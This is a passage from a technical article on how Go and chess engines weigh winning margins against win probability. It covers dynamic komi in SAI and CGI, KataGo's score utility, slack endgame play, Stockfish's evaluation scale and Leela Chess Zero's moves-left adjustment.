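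With these outputs, an engine can find the right komi directly instead of searching one point at a time. If its win rate at the real komi is between 45% and 55%, it keeps that komi. Otherwise, it finds the nearest komi that would bring the win rate into that range and moves part of the way there. Suppose the engine is playing Black at a komi of 7.5, and its win rate would be 57% at 10.5 and 53% at 11.5. The target is 11.5, a shift of 4 points. The engine applies 97% of the shift at the start of the game, 80% at move 100 and 30% at move 200.

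Wu and colleagues compared this method with their own versions of Baudiš's on the full board. Each version played 250 games at each handicap against an older version of their program, CGI, at one second per move. In the handicap games it played White, so it started behind. (A one-stone handicap means only that Black moves first and White gets a komi of 0.5.) The methods won this often:

| Method | Even | 1 stone | 2 stones | 3 stones | 4 stones |
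|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dynamic komi | 80.8% | 74.0% | 50.0% | 30.4% | 10.8% |
| Average score, from playouts | 80.0% | 76.0% | 58.0% | 38.0% | 22.0% |
| Average score, from the network's prediction of who will own each point | 78.0% | 77.6% | 54.0% | 31.6% | 20.4% |
| Average score, from both | 79.6% | 74.4% | 49.2% | 34.0% | 12.8% |
| Win rate, one point at a time | 82.0% | 71.6% | 46.8% | 30.4% | 9.2% |
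| Win rate, from the 41 outputs | 83.2% | 80.0% | 57.2% | 41.6% | 18.4% |

Chance could explain all the differences in the even games. It could also explain the new method's advantage over no dynamic komi at one and two handicap stones, but this is unlikely at three and four. Adjusting komi by the playouts' average score did about as well overall as the new method, so the experiment doesn't establish which of the two is better.

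The win-rate method that had worked best in Pachi didn't help here. Wu and colleagues explain that each point of komi changes a value network's win rate much more than it changes a playout win rate, so adjusting komi one point at a time was too slow.

With an ordinary value network and dynamic komi applied only to the playouts, the new method won 10.4% of the four-stone games, compared with 18.4% when the network could adjust too. Part of that drop may be because the ordinary network is weaker in general. In even games, a program with the 41 outputs and the ownership predictions beat one with the ordinary network 67.6% of the time.

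Morandin and colleagues criticized these labels for treating one finished game as evidence about every komi. The labels are reliable only if the players fought for every point. Suppose Black leads by 19 points on the board, wastes 10 because the game is already won, and finishes 9 ahead. The network then learns that Black would have lost at a komi of 12.5, although Black might have kept the points if it had needed them. Slack play in the training games therefore distorts the labels that are meant to help prevent it.

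### SAI's two numbers

Morandin and colleagues solved this by having SAI play training games at many different komi values. Instead of 41 separate outputs, its network produces two numbers, α and β. They extend the S-shaped curve described earlier to any number of bonus points x:

win rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (α + k + x)))

Here α is the number of points by which the player to move expects to lead on the board, before komi, and k is the komi, positive for White and negative for Black. The expected final margin is α + k. The steepness of the curve, β, is higher when that margin is more certain. At the end of a game, β should be around 10, because a single point then decides the game. At the start of a game between very weak players on the full board, it might be as low as 0.01.

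To play for a larger margin, SAI imagines that it has fewer points than it really does. A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far it goes. Suppose SAI expects to win by 10 points and β is 0.4:

1. SAI calculates its real win rate, which is 98.2%.
2. It moves that figure toward 50%. With λ at 0.5 it goes halfway, to 74.1%.
3. It works out how many points it would have to lose for its win rate to fall that far, which is 7.4.
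4. For each position in its search, it averages the win rate over every imaginary penalty from 0 to 7.4 points.

A second setting, μ, moves the other end of the range in the same way, so that the average no longer has to include the real komi. If λ and μ are both 1, SAI treats the current position as exactly even and tries to win every point it can. In this example, an extra point would raise the value of a move by about this much:

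| λ | μ | Penalties included | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0.7 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 7.4 points | 3.3 percentage points |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 10 points | 4.8 percentage points |
| 1 | 1 | 10 points only | 10.0 percentage points |

SAI chooses the range based on the current position and keeps it for the whole search. If it chose a new range for each future position it considered, it would give itself bonus points after a blunder, making the blunder look less serious than it was.

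### Training on games with a changed komi

A training game only tells the network who won at one komi, which isn't enough to determine both α and β. SAI therefore sometimes returns to a position from a finished game and plays on from there with a different komi:

1. It plays a game from the empty board with a komi close to the fair one.
2. It picks positions from that game at random, with a 2% chance for each in the 9 by 9 experiments.
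3. From each of these positions, it starts a new game with the komi that its network thinks would make the position even.
4. It trains on both games, and may branch again from the new one.

If White is 15 points behind on the board, for example, the new game has a komi of about 15. The position would be hopeless for White under the normal rules, but with this komi either side can win. The network learns to play lopsided boards from games in which a few points can change the result. This also helps with the shortage of training on decided positions.

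The first attempts on a 7 by 7 board didn't reach the level of Leela Zero, the program on which SAI is based. The ninth attempt was much better, after Morandin and colleagues gave every position the same chance of starting a new game. The resulting networks estimated the fair komi at about 9 points, which agrees with the accepted value for that board. In simple positions near the end of a game, their estimates of the margin were usually within half a point.

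Morandin and colleagues also gave 13 of these networks five positions with more than one winning move. In two of the positions, the networks already chose the move worth the most points more than 90% of the time with λ at 0. In the other three, they chose it more often as λ increased. The 7 by 7 board was too small to test whether this would lead to bigger wins over whole games.

### SAI on the 9 by 9 board

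The 9 by 9 version did win by more, as the earlier figures against equal and weaker networks show. The largest gain came when White played the weakest network with λ and μ both at 1, but Morandin and colleagues report that White's share of wins fell from 97.2% to 80.8%. With λ at 1 and μ at 0, White gained 9.1 points and still won 96.5% of its games. The loss of strength against this opponent was therefore very small only at the milder settings.

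To find out whether the extra points came from better moves, Morandin and colleagues compared SAI with a strong 9 by 9 version of Leela Zero. Each engine played 200 games as White against the same weak network, with SAI's λ set to 1 and μ to 0. Leela Zero won all 200 and SAI won 194. Two strong amateurs then examined 20 wins by each engine without knowing which engine had played which game.

| | Leela Zero | SAI |
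|---|---|---|
| Average winning margin | 6.3 points | 16.0 points |
| Games without an inferior move by the winner | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Leela Zero was the stronger engine, winning 359 of 400 games against SAI with these settings, but it wasted more points against a weak opponent, as we would expect from its training. The scoring target probably explains most of the difference in margin, since SAI's average margin as White against this opponent was only 7.5 points with λ at 0.

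In May 2019, SAI beat the Japanese professional Hayashi Kozo 3–0. It also played five games against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of about professional strength, and took on a larger points handicap after each win:

| Game | SAI's color | Komi | SAI's handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 7.5 | none | SAI won by 2.5 points |
| 2 | White | 5.5 | 2 points | SAI won by resignation |
| 3 | White | 3.5 | 4 points | SAI won by resignation |
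| 4 | White | 1.5 | 6 points | Oh won by resignation |
| 5 | Black | 13.5 | 6 points | SAI won by 1.5 points |

These games show that SAI can play well at unusual komi values, which Leela Zero's training didn't prepare it for. The games don't test the shifted target, because Morandin and colleagues cared most about winning and left λ and μ at 0. They noticed some inferior moves by SAI as a result, which seem to have started at move 20 in the first game against Oh.

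### When a false komi misleads the engine

An engine with a false komi is trying to win a different game from the one on the board, and the best move in one can be wrong in the other. The earlier example of safe and risky moves shows how this happens. Suppose the engine that is ahead gives its opponent 4 imaginary points, and the engine that is behind gives itself 5:

| Situation | Move | Real win rate | Win rate with the false komi |
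|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Safe | 84% | 50% |
| Ahead | Ambitious | 75% | 63% |
| Behind | Patient | 16% | 50% |
| Behind | Gamble | 21% | 32% |

In both cases the false komi makes the worse move look better. The engine that is ahead takes an unnecessary risk, which lowers its chance of winning by 9 percentage points. The engine that is behind chooses a move that loses by about 5 points, because it counts a loss of less than 5 as a win.

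The SAI experiments contain evidence of both errors. Morandin and colleagues compared a version that always shifted its target with one that did so only when its win rate was above 50%. With λ at 1 and μ at 0, the strong networks won this often, with their average margin in the games they won:

| Opponent and color | No shift | Always shifted | Shifted only when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, as White | 69%, by 9 points | 57%, by 14 | 61%, by 19 |
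| Equal, as Black | 30%, by 11 points | 12%, by 11 | 29%, by 16 |
| Weakest, as White | 97%, by 8 points | 97%, by 17 | 96%, by 24 |
| Weakest, as Black | 97%, by 17 points | 90%, by 27 | 96%, by 35 |

Black is the underdog between equals at this komi, and it won less than half as many games when SAI always shifted its target. It regained nearly all of those wins when SAI used the real komi while behind. This fits Morandin and colleagues' expectation that overestimating its chances would hurt a losing engine. White won less often than with no shift even when SAI shifted its target only while ahead, probably because it took unnecessary risks against an opponent strong enough to punish them.

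Against a much weaker opponent, false optimism can be useful. Morandin and colleagues had the strong networks play White against the weakest one, which started with two black stones on the board, and gave White 6 points in partial compensation. Two of the three strong networks each won less than 5% of these games with λ at 0, but won 12.0% and 22.5% with λ at 0.5. The third network didn't improve, and raising λ to 1 helped none of them further. When the setting helped, it probably did so by keeping White's deficit small enough for White to profit from Black's mistakes. Morandin and colleagues suggest that SAI should return to the real komi once such a mistake makes the game winnable, but they didn't test this.

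Stefan had proposed a more cautious use of dynamic komi. The engine first searches with the real komi. If the two best moves have clearly different win rates, it plays the better one. If they are almost tied, it searches again with a false komi, considering only moves whose real win rate is close to the best. It repeats this with a larger false komi each time until one move stands out. In the table of safe and risky moves, this engine would still choose the safe move when ahead and the gamble when behind, because the two moves' real win rates are too far apart to count as almost tied.

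The extra searches take time, and an engine that misjudges the position can still include a losing move among the near-ties. Stefan reported no test games, so we don't know how much strength his rule would add or how many points it would save.

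## How does KataGo value points without gambling for them?

Dynamic komi can mislead an engine because it changes which results count as wins. Other corrections leave that unchanged and include the score margin in the utility, the number an engine assigns to a result and tries to maximize on average. A win still counts for far more than a loss, but a win by 20 points counts for slightly more than a win by half a point.

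The programmer then has to decide how much each point should count. If points count too little, noise in the search hides the difference between a good move and a slack one. If they count too much, the engine again gambles on rare, huge wins, as the first Monte Carlo programs could.

### Value scaling in Fuego and Pachi

Fuego, an open-source program developed mainly at the University of Alberta, used a small bonus of this kind. In *FUEGO*, Enzenberger, Müller and colleagues write that the program slightly raised the value of a playout if it ended with a larger score, and also if it was short. This let Fuego rank moves even when all of them win or all of them lose. They also argue that a larger lead leaves more room for later errors. They report that the bonuses made Fuego slightly stronger, but give no figure.

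Pachi copied the score bonus, which Baudiš calls value scaling. Seen from Black's side, the value of a finished playout is

value = 0.92 × result + 0.04 + 0.04 × (score margin / 40)

The result is 1 if Black wins and 0 if Black loses. The margin is positive if Black wins and negative if Black loses, and it is capped at 40 points in either direction. Baudiš calls 0.04 the scale and 40 the range.

| Result for Black | Value |
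|---|---|
| Win by 40 points or more | 1.000 |
| Win by 10.5 points | 0.9705 |
| Win by 0.5 points | 0.9605 |
| Loss by 0.5 points | 0.0395 |
| Loss by 10.5 points | 0.0295 |
| Loss by 40 points or more | 0.000 |

Each extra point adds 0.001, while turning a narrow loss into a narrow win adds 0.921. In the earlier 9 by 9 example, this formula gives the solid move an average value of 0.869 and the wild move 0.134, so Pachi would choose the solid move.

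The bonus also makes slack moves easier to detect. In the earlier example of an engine 30 points ahead, telling apart two moves that differ by one point takes about 6,400 playouts per move with the bonus, down from about 63,000, because the bonus triples the gap between the two moves' values and hardly changes the noise.

That is still a lot of playouts. Fuego and Pachi were also among the programs that found the best endgame move only about half the time when the game was already won. If those versions used the score bonus, it was too weak to prevent slack play.

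Baudiš suggested varying the weight given to points, for example by move number or by how many stones were still in danger. He expected this to improve both Pachi's results and the look of its moves, but left it for future work.

### KataGo's formula

KataGo gives points more weight than Pachi did and limits how much a large margin can earn. Wu defines its utility as

utility = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

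where

- x is the final score margin, including komi, from the point of view of the player choosing the move
- sign(x) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss
- c is the weight given to the score
- x₀ is the margin on which the score curve is centered
- b is the width of the board, which is 19 on a full-size board.

The second term, the score utility, uses the arctangent, whose curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Multiplying the arctangent by 2/π keeps it between −1 and 1, so the score utility lies between −c and c. In KataGo's main training run, Wu started with c at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days.

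These numbers are easier to judge as percentage points of win rate. Raising the win rate from 0% to 100% raises the first term from −1 to +1, so one percentage point is worth 0.02. With c at 0.4, a point near the center of the curve adds 0.4 × (2/π) / 19 = 0.0134, which is worth about 0.7 percentage points of win rate. Larger gains are worth less per point:

| Certain gain from the center | Worth in win rate | Per point |
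|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.7 percentage points | 0.67 |
| 5 points | 3.3 percentage points | 0.66 |
| 10 points | 6.2 percentage points | 0.62 |
| 20 points | 10.3 percentage points | 0.52 |
| 50 points | 15.4 percentage points | 0.31 |
| 150 points | 18.4 percentage points | 0.12 |

Suppose KataGo has already won the game and can choose between a certain gain of 5 points and a 5% chance of gaining 150. The gamble gains 7.5 points on average, so an engine that maximizes its average score would take it. For KataGo, the certain gain is worth 3.3 percentage points, while the gamble is worth only 0.9 (5% of 18.4). KataGo would prefer the gamble only if it succeeded more than about 18% of the time.

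The curve also flattens for losses, so a small chance of losing by a huge margin barely lowers the value KataGo gives a move. This matters only when KataGo is already behind. When it is ahead, a move that risks losing 150 points also risks losing the game, which lowers the first term.

### Why the center moves

At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀, the center of the score utility curve, to the final margin its network predicts from the current position. If the center stayed at zero, the score utility would level off just as the win rate does. An extra point would be worth 0.67 percentage points in an even game, but only 0.19 with a 30-point lead and 0.06 with a 60-point lead. Moving the center keeps the current position on the steep part of the curve.

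Like SAI, and for the same reason, KataGo chooses this reference point only once per search.

KataGo shifts only the score curve. The first term, for winning or losing, still changes sign at a margin of zero, so KataGo avoids the main danger of a false komi, which is counting a narrow loss as a win.

### How KataGo averages over uncertain scores

During the search, KataGo doesn't know the final margin of a position. Its network predicts the win rate directly, along with a mean and a variance for the margin. KataGo treats the margin as a bell curve with that mean and variance, and calculates the average height of the score curve across it:

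expected score utility = ∫ score utility(x) × N(x; mean, variance) dx

Here N is the height of the bell curve at x. KataGo looks up the integral in a precomputed table, since solving it for each position would be slow. It then adds the result to the value of the predicted win rate, and the search averages these totals as usual.

KataGo applies the formula to each possible result and then averages, so the 150-point success counts at its reduced value. If KataGo applied the formula to the mean instead, the gamble's mean gain of 7.5 points would be worth 4.8 percentage points, and the gamble would score higher than the certain 5 points.

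A bell curve describes such a gamble poorly, though, because the only real outcomes are 0 and 150. A bell curve with the same mean and variance values the gamble at about 2.4 percentage points instead of the correct 0.9. This is still below the 3.3 for the certain gain, and the error shrinks once the search goes deep enough to evaluate the two outcomes separately.

KataGo's network also predicts a probability for every possible score, but Wu used only the mean and variance because they are convenient to store when KataGo keeps part of its search tree from one move to the next. They are convenient presumably because KataGo can use them to recalculate the score utility whenever the center moves.

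With a standard deviation of 10 points, this averaging lowers the value of a point near the center from 0.67 to about 0.56 percentage points. One more point then adds the following to an engine's utility, again measured in percentage points of win rate:

| Expected lead | Win rate only | With KataGo's score utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 points | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 20 points | 0.5 | 1.0 |
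| 30 points | 0.04 | 0.6 |

In an even game, the score utility makes little difference. At 30 points ahead, it provides nearly all of the incentive to play well.

### How much risk does KataGo take for points?

The table applies KataGo's formula to the earlier example of safe and risky moves, where a false komi led to the wrong choice both times. It assumes the score curve is centered on the expected margin of the less risky move. The last two columns are in percentage points of win rate.

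| Situation | Move | Win rate | Score utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Safe | 84.1% | 0 | 84.1 |
| Ahead | Ambitious | 74.8% | +2.1 | 76.9 |
| Behind | Patient | 15.9% | 0 | 15.9 |
| Behind | Gamble | 21.2% | −3.4 | 17.8 |

KataGo would play safe when ahead and gamble when behind, like an engine that maximizes only its win rate. But its score utility makes the gamble less attractive, cutting its advantage from 5.3 percentage points to 1.9. If the gamble's chances were slightly worse, KataGo would choose the patient move.

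However, KataGo gives up some winning chances for points. Suppose one move is certain to win by half a point, while another would usually win by 20.5 points but otherwise lose by half a point. With c at 0.4, KataGo would choose the second move if the risk of losing was below about 9%. That is far more than uPWarrior's proposed limit of 0.01 percentage points. The formula therefore stops KataGo from chasing unlikely gains, but not from taking moderate risks for likely ones. Real positions rarely offer such a clear trade, and Wu doesn't report how often the score utility changed KataGo's choice of move.

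The score utility also gives limited protection against tricks that the search overrates. In the earlier example of a pointless threat that loses a point, KataGo's formula raises the share of bad replies needed to make the threat look attractive from about 1.4% to a little over 2%. KataGo still needs its search to show that the threat doesn't work.

### Predicting the score as a training aid

During training, KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. This is easy to confuse with the score utility, but these predictions would help the network learn even if the engine maximized only its chance of winning.

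If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't identify the corner, so the network needs many games to learn where it went wrong. The ownership prediction shows exactly where the error occurred. Wu suggests that, in general, when a result consists of smaller parts, training a network to predict the parts will probably help it predict the whole.

Wu combined two penalties to train the network to predict the score. The first shrinks as the network gives a higher probability to the exact final score. The second also takes into account how close the network's guesses are, so if the real margin is 7 points, predicting a 6-point win brings a smaller penalty than predicting a 30-point win.

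To measure the effect, Wu did shorter training runs of about two days, each with one feature removed. He then rated the resulting networks by having them play about 147,000 games against each other.

| Feature removed | Rating | Extra training time needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1329 | none |
| Forced exploration of unusual moves, with the wasted playouts left out of training | 1276 | 25% |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1255 | 30% |
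| Mixing of fast and slow searches | 1242 | 37% |
| Go-specific inputs and minor optimizations | 1168 | 55% |
| Layers that summarize the whole board | 1153 | 60% |
| Ownership and score predictions | 1139 | 65% |

Removing the ownership and score predictions weakened the network the most. A gap of 190 rating points means the stronger network would win about 75% of games.

We can't tell from this result whether the score utility makes KataGo stronger, because none of the runs removed only that utility. The utility also depends on a predicted margin, and Wu doesn't explain how the run without score predictions calculated it. Some of the drop could therefore come from a score utility based on bad estimates.

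### Evidence for the score utility itself

Wu reports no direct test of the score utility. He introduced it to make KataGo more useful for analyzing human games and playing with handicaps, not to win more even games. A Jane Street post credits the secondary goal of scoring points for KataGo's popularity in handicap games, but doesn't compare KataGo to a version without that goal.

KataGo, which values points, has beaten ELF OpenGo, a top engine that learned only from wins and losses. KataGo won 239 of 400 games when both engines used 1,600 playouts per move, and 246 and 254 of 400 under two time limits. These results are indirect evidence about whether valuing points weakens play, because KataGo also differed from ELF in all the features listed above, and those improvements could hide any loss of strength.

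A direct test would take fairly little compute. KataGo's users can set the weight of the score to zero, so someone could play this version against the normal one, using the same network for both. The match would show what the score utility does during the search, but not its full effect, because the network would still have learned from games in which both sides played for points. Measuring the full effect would require a new training run with c at zero from the start.

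### Playing lost games to the end

As mentioned earlier, KataGo plays its training games to the end, and its score utility lets it learn something from the extra moves. To save time, it speeds up play once one side has clearly won:

1. Normally, KataGo runs a full search on a quarter of its turns and a fast one on the rest. Later in the main run, the limits were 1,000 and 200 positions. It trains only on the turns with a full search.
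2. If the losing side's win rate has stayed below 5% for five turns in a row, KataGo lowers the limit for the full search. The limit falls from 1,000 toward 200 as the win rate falls from 5% toward zero.
3. It also records fewer of these positions for training. The chance of recording one falls from 100% at a win rate of 5% to 10% at a win rate of zero.

At a win rate of 2.5%, for example, the limit is 600 and KataGo records 55% of the positions that it would normally keep. (The paper prints the formula for the limit with the two numbers swapped, which would make the search longer as the game became more hopeless.)

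Wu writes that playing a game to the end takes only slightly more computation than resigning. It gives the network less biased training examples and removes the need to check how often the engine resigns games it could have won. It also produces the final score and the owner of each point, which the network learns to predict.

The score utility makes those final scores more reliable because it discourages slack play, which Morandin and colleagues pointed out can distort them.

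KataGo also trains with unusual komi values. In most training games, komi varies around 7 points with a standard deviation of 1, but in 5% of games the standard deviation is 10. The training data therefore includes some games in which the same board position leads to a different winner.

### KataGo's later settings

KataGo's developers have since split the score utility into two parts. Its sample settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, listed these defaults in May 2024:

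| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Weight of winning or losing | 1.0 |
| Weight of the static score utility | 0.10 |
| Weight of the dynamic score utility | 0.30 |
| Shift of the dynamic center toward zero | 20% |
| Scale of the dynamic curve | 0.75 |

KataGo's news page has since listed version 1.16.2, from June 2025, and new networks from March and April 2026, so the current defaults may be different.

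The two weights add up to 0.40, the value of c in Wu's paper. The names suggest that the static curve stays in place while the dynamic one moves with the expected score. If the scale of 0.75 multiplies the board width in the formula, a point near the center of the dynamic curve is still worth 0.67 percentage points, because 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. However, the dynamic part can now add at most 15 percentage points instead of 20, so it encourages playing for huge margins less.

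The file gives no reason for shifting the center toward zero, but the shift affects how much risk KataGo takes. If KataGo's expected lead is 30 points, the center moves to 24, unless a cap on the shift applies. This puts the current position on the upper part of the curve, where it starts to flatten. With the narrower curve, losing 10 points lowers the curve's value about 50% more than gaining 10 points raises it. This asymmetry favors safe moves when KataGo is ahead, and it reverses to favor risky moves when KataGo is behind.

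Other settings address complaints about how engines finish their games. One removes moves that only delay a loss. Another gives KataGo a slight incentive to pass at the right time rather than waste moves in its own territory. But the sample file cuts the search to 40% of its normal length once KataGo's win rate passes 95%, so that human opponents don't have to wait. The shorter search makes slack moves more likely when the win rate provides little guidance.

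### What does KataGo's score mean?

KataGo showed users its predicted final margin as "scoreMean," and many read it as the current lead in points. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, emerus (2019) objected to this reading after meeting players who were convinced that professionals were often 5 to 10 points apart by move 30.

In emerus's example, a player passes early in the game from a symmetrical position. This gives the opponent the advantage of moving first, so it should lose about twice the fair komi, or 14 to 15 points. KataGo estimated the loss at 19 or 20. Another member, jlt, checked this by changing the komi. KataGo's evaluation was nearly even at a komi of 7 before the pass and at −7 after it, which makes the pass a 14-point mistake.

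A member called Yakago explained the difference. The displayed score was the average result KataGo expected from playing against itself. In those games, the losing side takes risks to try to win, and these risks make the loss larger on average.

Later in the thread, Wu described a position with two possible moves. Move X leads to a simple endgame and a certain loss by about 4 points. Move Y complicates the game, which gives the player a slim chance of winning but an average loss of 20 points. KataGo plays move Y, so it displays a deficit of 20 points, although 4 extra points would have made the game even.

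Suppose the game was even until the player made a simple endgame mistake that lost exactly 4 points. KataGo's display would fall from 0 to −20, and a student would think the mistake lost 20 points. Wu therefore proposed training KataGo to predict how many points a player would need to make the game even. He expected this to make self-play training several percent less efficient.

Most members who responded supported the change, though Gomoto was happy with the old score. Wu then announced in the same thread that KataGo would show users the new number but continue to use the old one in its utility. He worried that switching the utility to the new number would break its mathematics. The utility averages over actual final results, and the number of points needed for an even game isn't one of them.

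The new number only partly solves the problem. If KataGo's search has found move Y and is likely to choose it, KataGo will report the position after move Y, including the points that move gives up.

Some of the large leads that emerus complained about may have been real. He pointed to a professional game in which KataGo gave White a clear lead by move 41. When xela analyzed it with 20,000 playouts, KataGo put White just over 7 points ahead at move 40, with a win rate of 71%. White won by only half a point, but by KataGo's evaluation both players made large mistakes later. ELF and a recent version of Leela Zero, which don't use the score, also had White ahead, with win rates of 72% and 76%, though this doesn't confirm the 7-point lead.

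The debate also produced a rough estimate of how many points KataGo gives up when it is losing. Wu attributed the extra 6 points in the estimated loss from a pass to sacrifices that the network predicted the losing side would make later for winning chances. KataGo therefore still takes risks when behind, despite its score utility. The estimate is uncertain because Wu found that a newer test version erred in the opposite direction, making differences look too small.

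### How much slack play remains?

The formula in Wu's paper sets a limit on how many points KataGo will give up for safety. With c at 0.4 and the curve centered on the current lead, it would give up this much to make a win certain:

| Current win rate | Most points KataGo would give up |
|---|---|
| 90% | 19 |
| 99% | 1.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.15 |

KataGo may therefore still play moves that look slack to a human when its chance of winning is 90%, but by 99.9%, any added safety isn't worth even one point. The careless endgame moves that Redmond noticed in AlphaGo's self-play would be mistakes by KataGo's standard, because they lost points without making the win safer.

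KataGo still makes such mistakes, because its score estimates contain errors and its searches are limited. The winning margins in Husna and Müller's endgame puzzles were tiny, so their tests don't measure how many points KataGo wastes when it is far ahead in a normal game. Studies of ordinary games can't easily measure this either, because they usually use KataGo itself to judge the play.

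## Do chess engines waste won positions too?

Some chess engines do, but they waste moves rather than points. A chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and a checkmate with a queen and two rooks counts the same as one with a single rook. An engine that optimizes only for the result may therefore move its pieces back and forth in a won ending, give up a piece it could have kept, or take 150 moves to win a game it could have won in 30. Chess players call this "shuffling" or "trolling." Smith (2021) equated Leela Chess Zero's trolling in won games with slack play in Go in *KataGo*, a discussion among followers of the Leela engine.

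The rules limit how long this can last. A player can claim a draw if the same position occurs three times, or if both sides make 50 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. The winning side must therefore make progress eventually, but a single pawn move resets the 50-move count, and the shuffling can start again. The extra moves also use up the engine's time, and each one is another chance to make a mistake.

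### Leela and Stockfish

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess version of the Go engine Leela Zero. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) describes it as a reproduction of AlphaZero that runs on volunteers' computing power. Its value network learns from the results of self-play games. The value of a position, Q, runs from −1 for a certain loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a certain win. A mate in three moves and a win that takes 150 are both worth +1, so Leela's value saturates in won positions, as a Go engine's does.

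Until version 0.23, Leela could find a checkmate and play some other good move instead, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lc0*, which collects the release notes for Leela's software. This probably happened because the search chooses the move with the most visits, and a mating move valued at 1.00 doesn't always get more visits than a move valued at 0.99.

Leela also learned about checkmate slowly because it trained on results. In the forum thread *Missing Mates* (2018), one user complained that Leela was still very bad at recognizing checkmate after playing over 700,000 games, more than 85% of which ended in it. Lucien Grondin replied that self-play seemed to find checkmates by pure luck, and that each one affected only the evaluations of positions from that game.

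Stockfish, the strongest traditional engine, measures its advantage in pawns. It also scores a forced mate higher the sooner it comes. So even when Stockfish is winning, it can still improve its score by capturing another pawn or finding a shorter mate.

This resembles the early Go programs that maximized points, but those programs averaged over good and bad replies, so they favored moves with a small chance of a huge win. Stockfish's search assumes the opponent will play the best reply the search can find, so a trick with an obvious refutation gets the score of the position after the refutation.

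The two designs have become less distinct. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a small neural network, and its scores depend much less on counting pieces. For Stockfish 19, the latest major release, developers trained this network on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had scored. Much of Stockfish's judgment therefore comes indirectly from a network that learned from results, but Stockfish's search still prefers quicker mates.

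### What does a score of +1.00 mean?

A Stockfish score of +1.00 used to mean an advantage worth one pawn. Since a change in November 2022 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815*, 2022), it has meant a 50% chance of winning. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the old unit no longer made much sense because the engine is so strong and its evaluation is so loosely tied to material. A score of 0.00 means that winning and losing are equally likely, and that nearly every game would end in a draw.

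The developers fit the conversion to games between Stockfish versions of about equal strength. They updated it in September 2026 with data from about 2 million games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). In a typical middlegame, the new model gives

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − score) / 0.199))

Reversing the sign of the score in the same formula gives the chance of losing, and the remaining probability is the chance of a draw.

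| Score | Win | Draw | Gain in winning chances from another 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.4 percentage points |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 4.3 percentage points |
| +1.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 12.3 percentage points |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.3 percentage points |
| +3.00 | 99.996% | 0.004% | 0.002 percentage points |

An engine that maximized the second column would have almost no reason to prefer a score of +6 to one of +3. Stockfish does prefer +6, because it chooses moves by the score and uses the model only for display. After the September update, a position that had shown about +0.78 showed +1.00, but Stockfish's moves stayed the same.

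Leela has to convert in the other direction, from values to pawns. In 2020 it used the formula

score in pawns = 0.90 × tan(1.5637541897 × Q)

which appears in Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020). When Q rose from 0.98 to 0.99, the displayed score jumped from +23.5 to +39.7. A spectator might have thought that Leela had won a great deal of material, when its estimate had changed by only a hundredth. Since version 0.30, from 2023, Leela's default display has followed Stockfish's convention, so +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning in both engines.

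### Leela's long wins

The best-documented examples come from the 2020 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), where Leela played Stockfish. The engines played each opening twice, swapping colors for the second game. The British grandmaster Matthew Sadler reviewed the match in *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal* and found seven openings in which White won both games, so each engine won once from the same starting position. Stockfish took 62 moves on average to win its seven games, while Leela took 134.

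Slack play doesn't explain all of the difference, because the count starts at the beginning of the game and so includes the time each engine took to reach a winning position. Sadler says Leela grinds its opponents down, which takes longer than attacking the king directly. He also thought Leela won one of these games beautifully, although it took 181 moves.

Game 12 is a clearer case. By move 87, Leela had completely outplayed Stockfish, which evaluated its own position as more than 5 pawns worse. But Leela had spent a long time shuffling its pieces, and its clock was running low. Sadler writes that human players also repeat moves when they have the advantage, to gain time and wear down the opponent, but Leela's shuffling seemed only to get it into time trouble. Leela still won, though Sadler felt that the game almost went wrong for it a few times.

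Stockfish helped Leela by pushing a pawn, a move Sadler called desperate. He thought this broke the deadlock when Stockfish could have waited and left Leela to find a way through. So an engine that measures its advantage in pawns can also worsen a losing position, because waiting has no value if its search already predicts that the position will get worse.

Sadler also warns against treating every quiet move as a waste. After playing endings of this kind from Leela's side against another engine, Komodo, he appreciated the shuffling better and wrote that "a fair amount of it does have some point!"

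### The moves-left output

Leela's developers addressed the problem in version 0.25, released in spring 2020, by adding an output to the network called the "moves left head." It predicts how many plies remain in the game, where one ply is a move by one player. The training data comes from self-play, since the program can count the remaining plies from every position once a game is over.

The developers hoped the prediction would lead the search toward shorter wins. They also planned to use it when generating training games, so that the network would learn to shuffle less even when the search didn't use the prediction. Other possible uses were managing the clock and showing users how long the game would probably last.

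When Leela's search decides which move to examine next, it picks the one with the highest total of

Q + U + M

Here Q and U are the usual average value and bonus for rarely tried moves, and M is the adjustment for game length. When Leela is winning, M is positive for moves that shorten the game and negative for moves that lengthen it. When Leela is losing, the signs reverse, so it tries to hold out longer. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* describes how several settings limit the adjustment:

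1. Leela multiplies the predicted change in game length by a small number, the slope.
2. It caps the result at 0.03 in either direction.
3. It multiplies this by 1.65 × |Q| − 0.65 × Q², which equals 1 when a win or a loss is certain and shrinks as the game gets closer.
4. It makes no adjustment at all unless Q is above 0.80 or below −0.80. Since version 0.30, the adjustment has grown smoothly from this threshold instead of jumping.

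The documentation shows the slope as 0.00, presumably because it rounds to two decimals, since a slope of zero would switch the adjustment off. Suppose the slope is 0.003, and Leela is winning in a position where it expects another 80 plies. With the multiplier in step 3 rounded to 1, two moves might compare like this:

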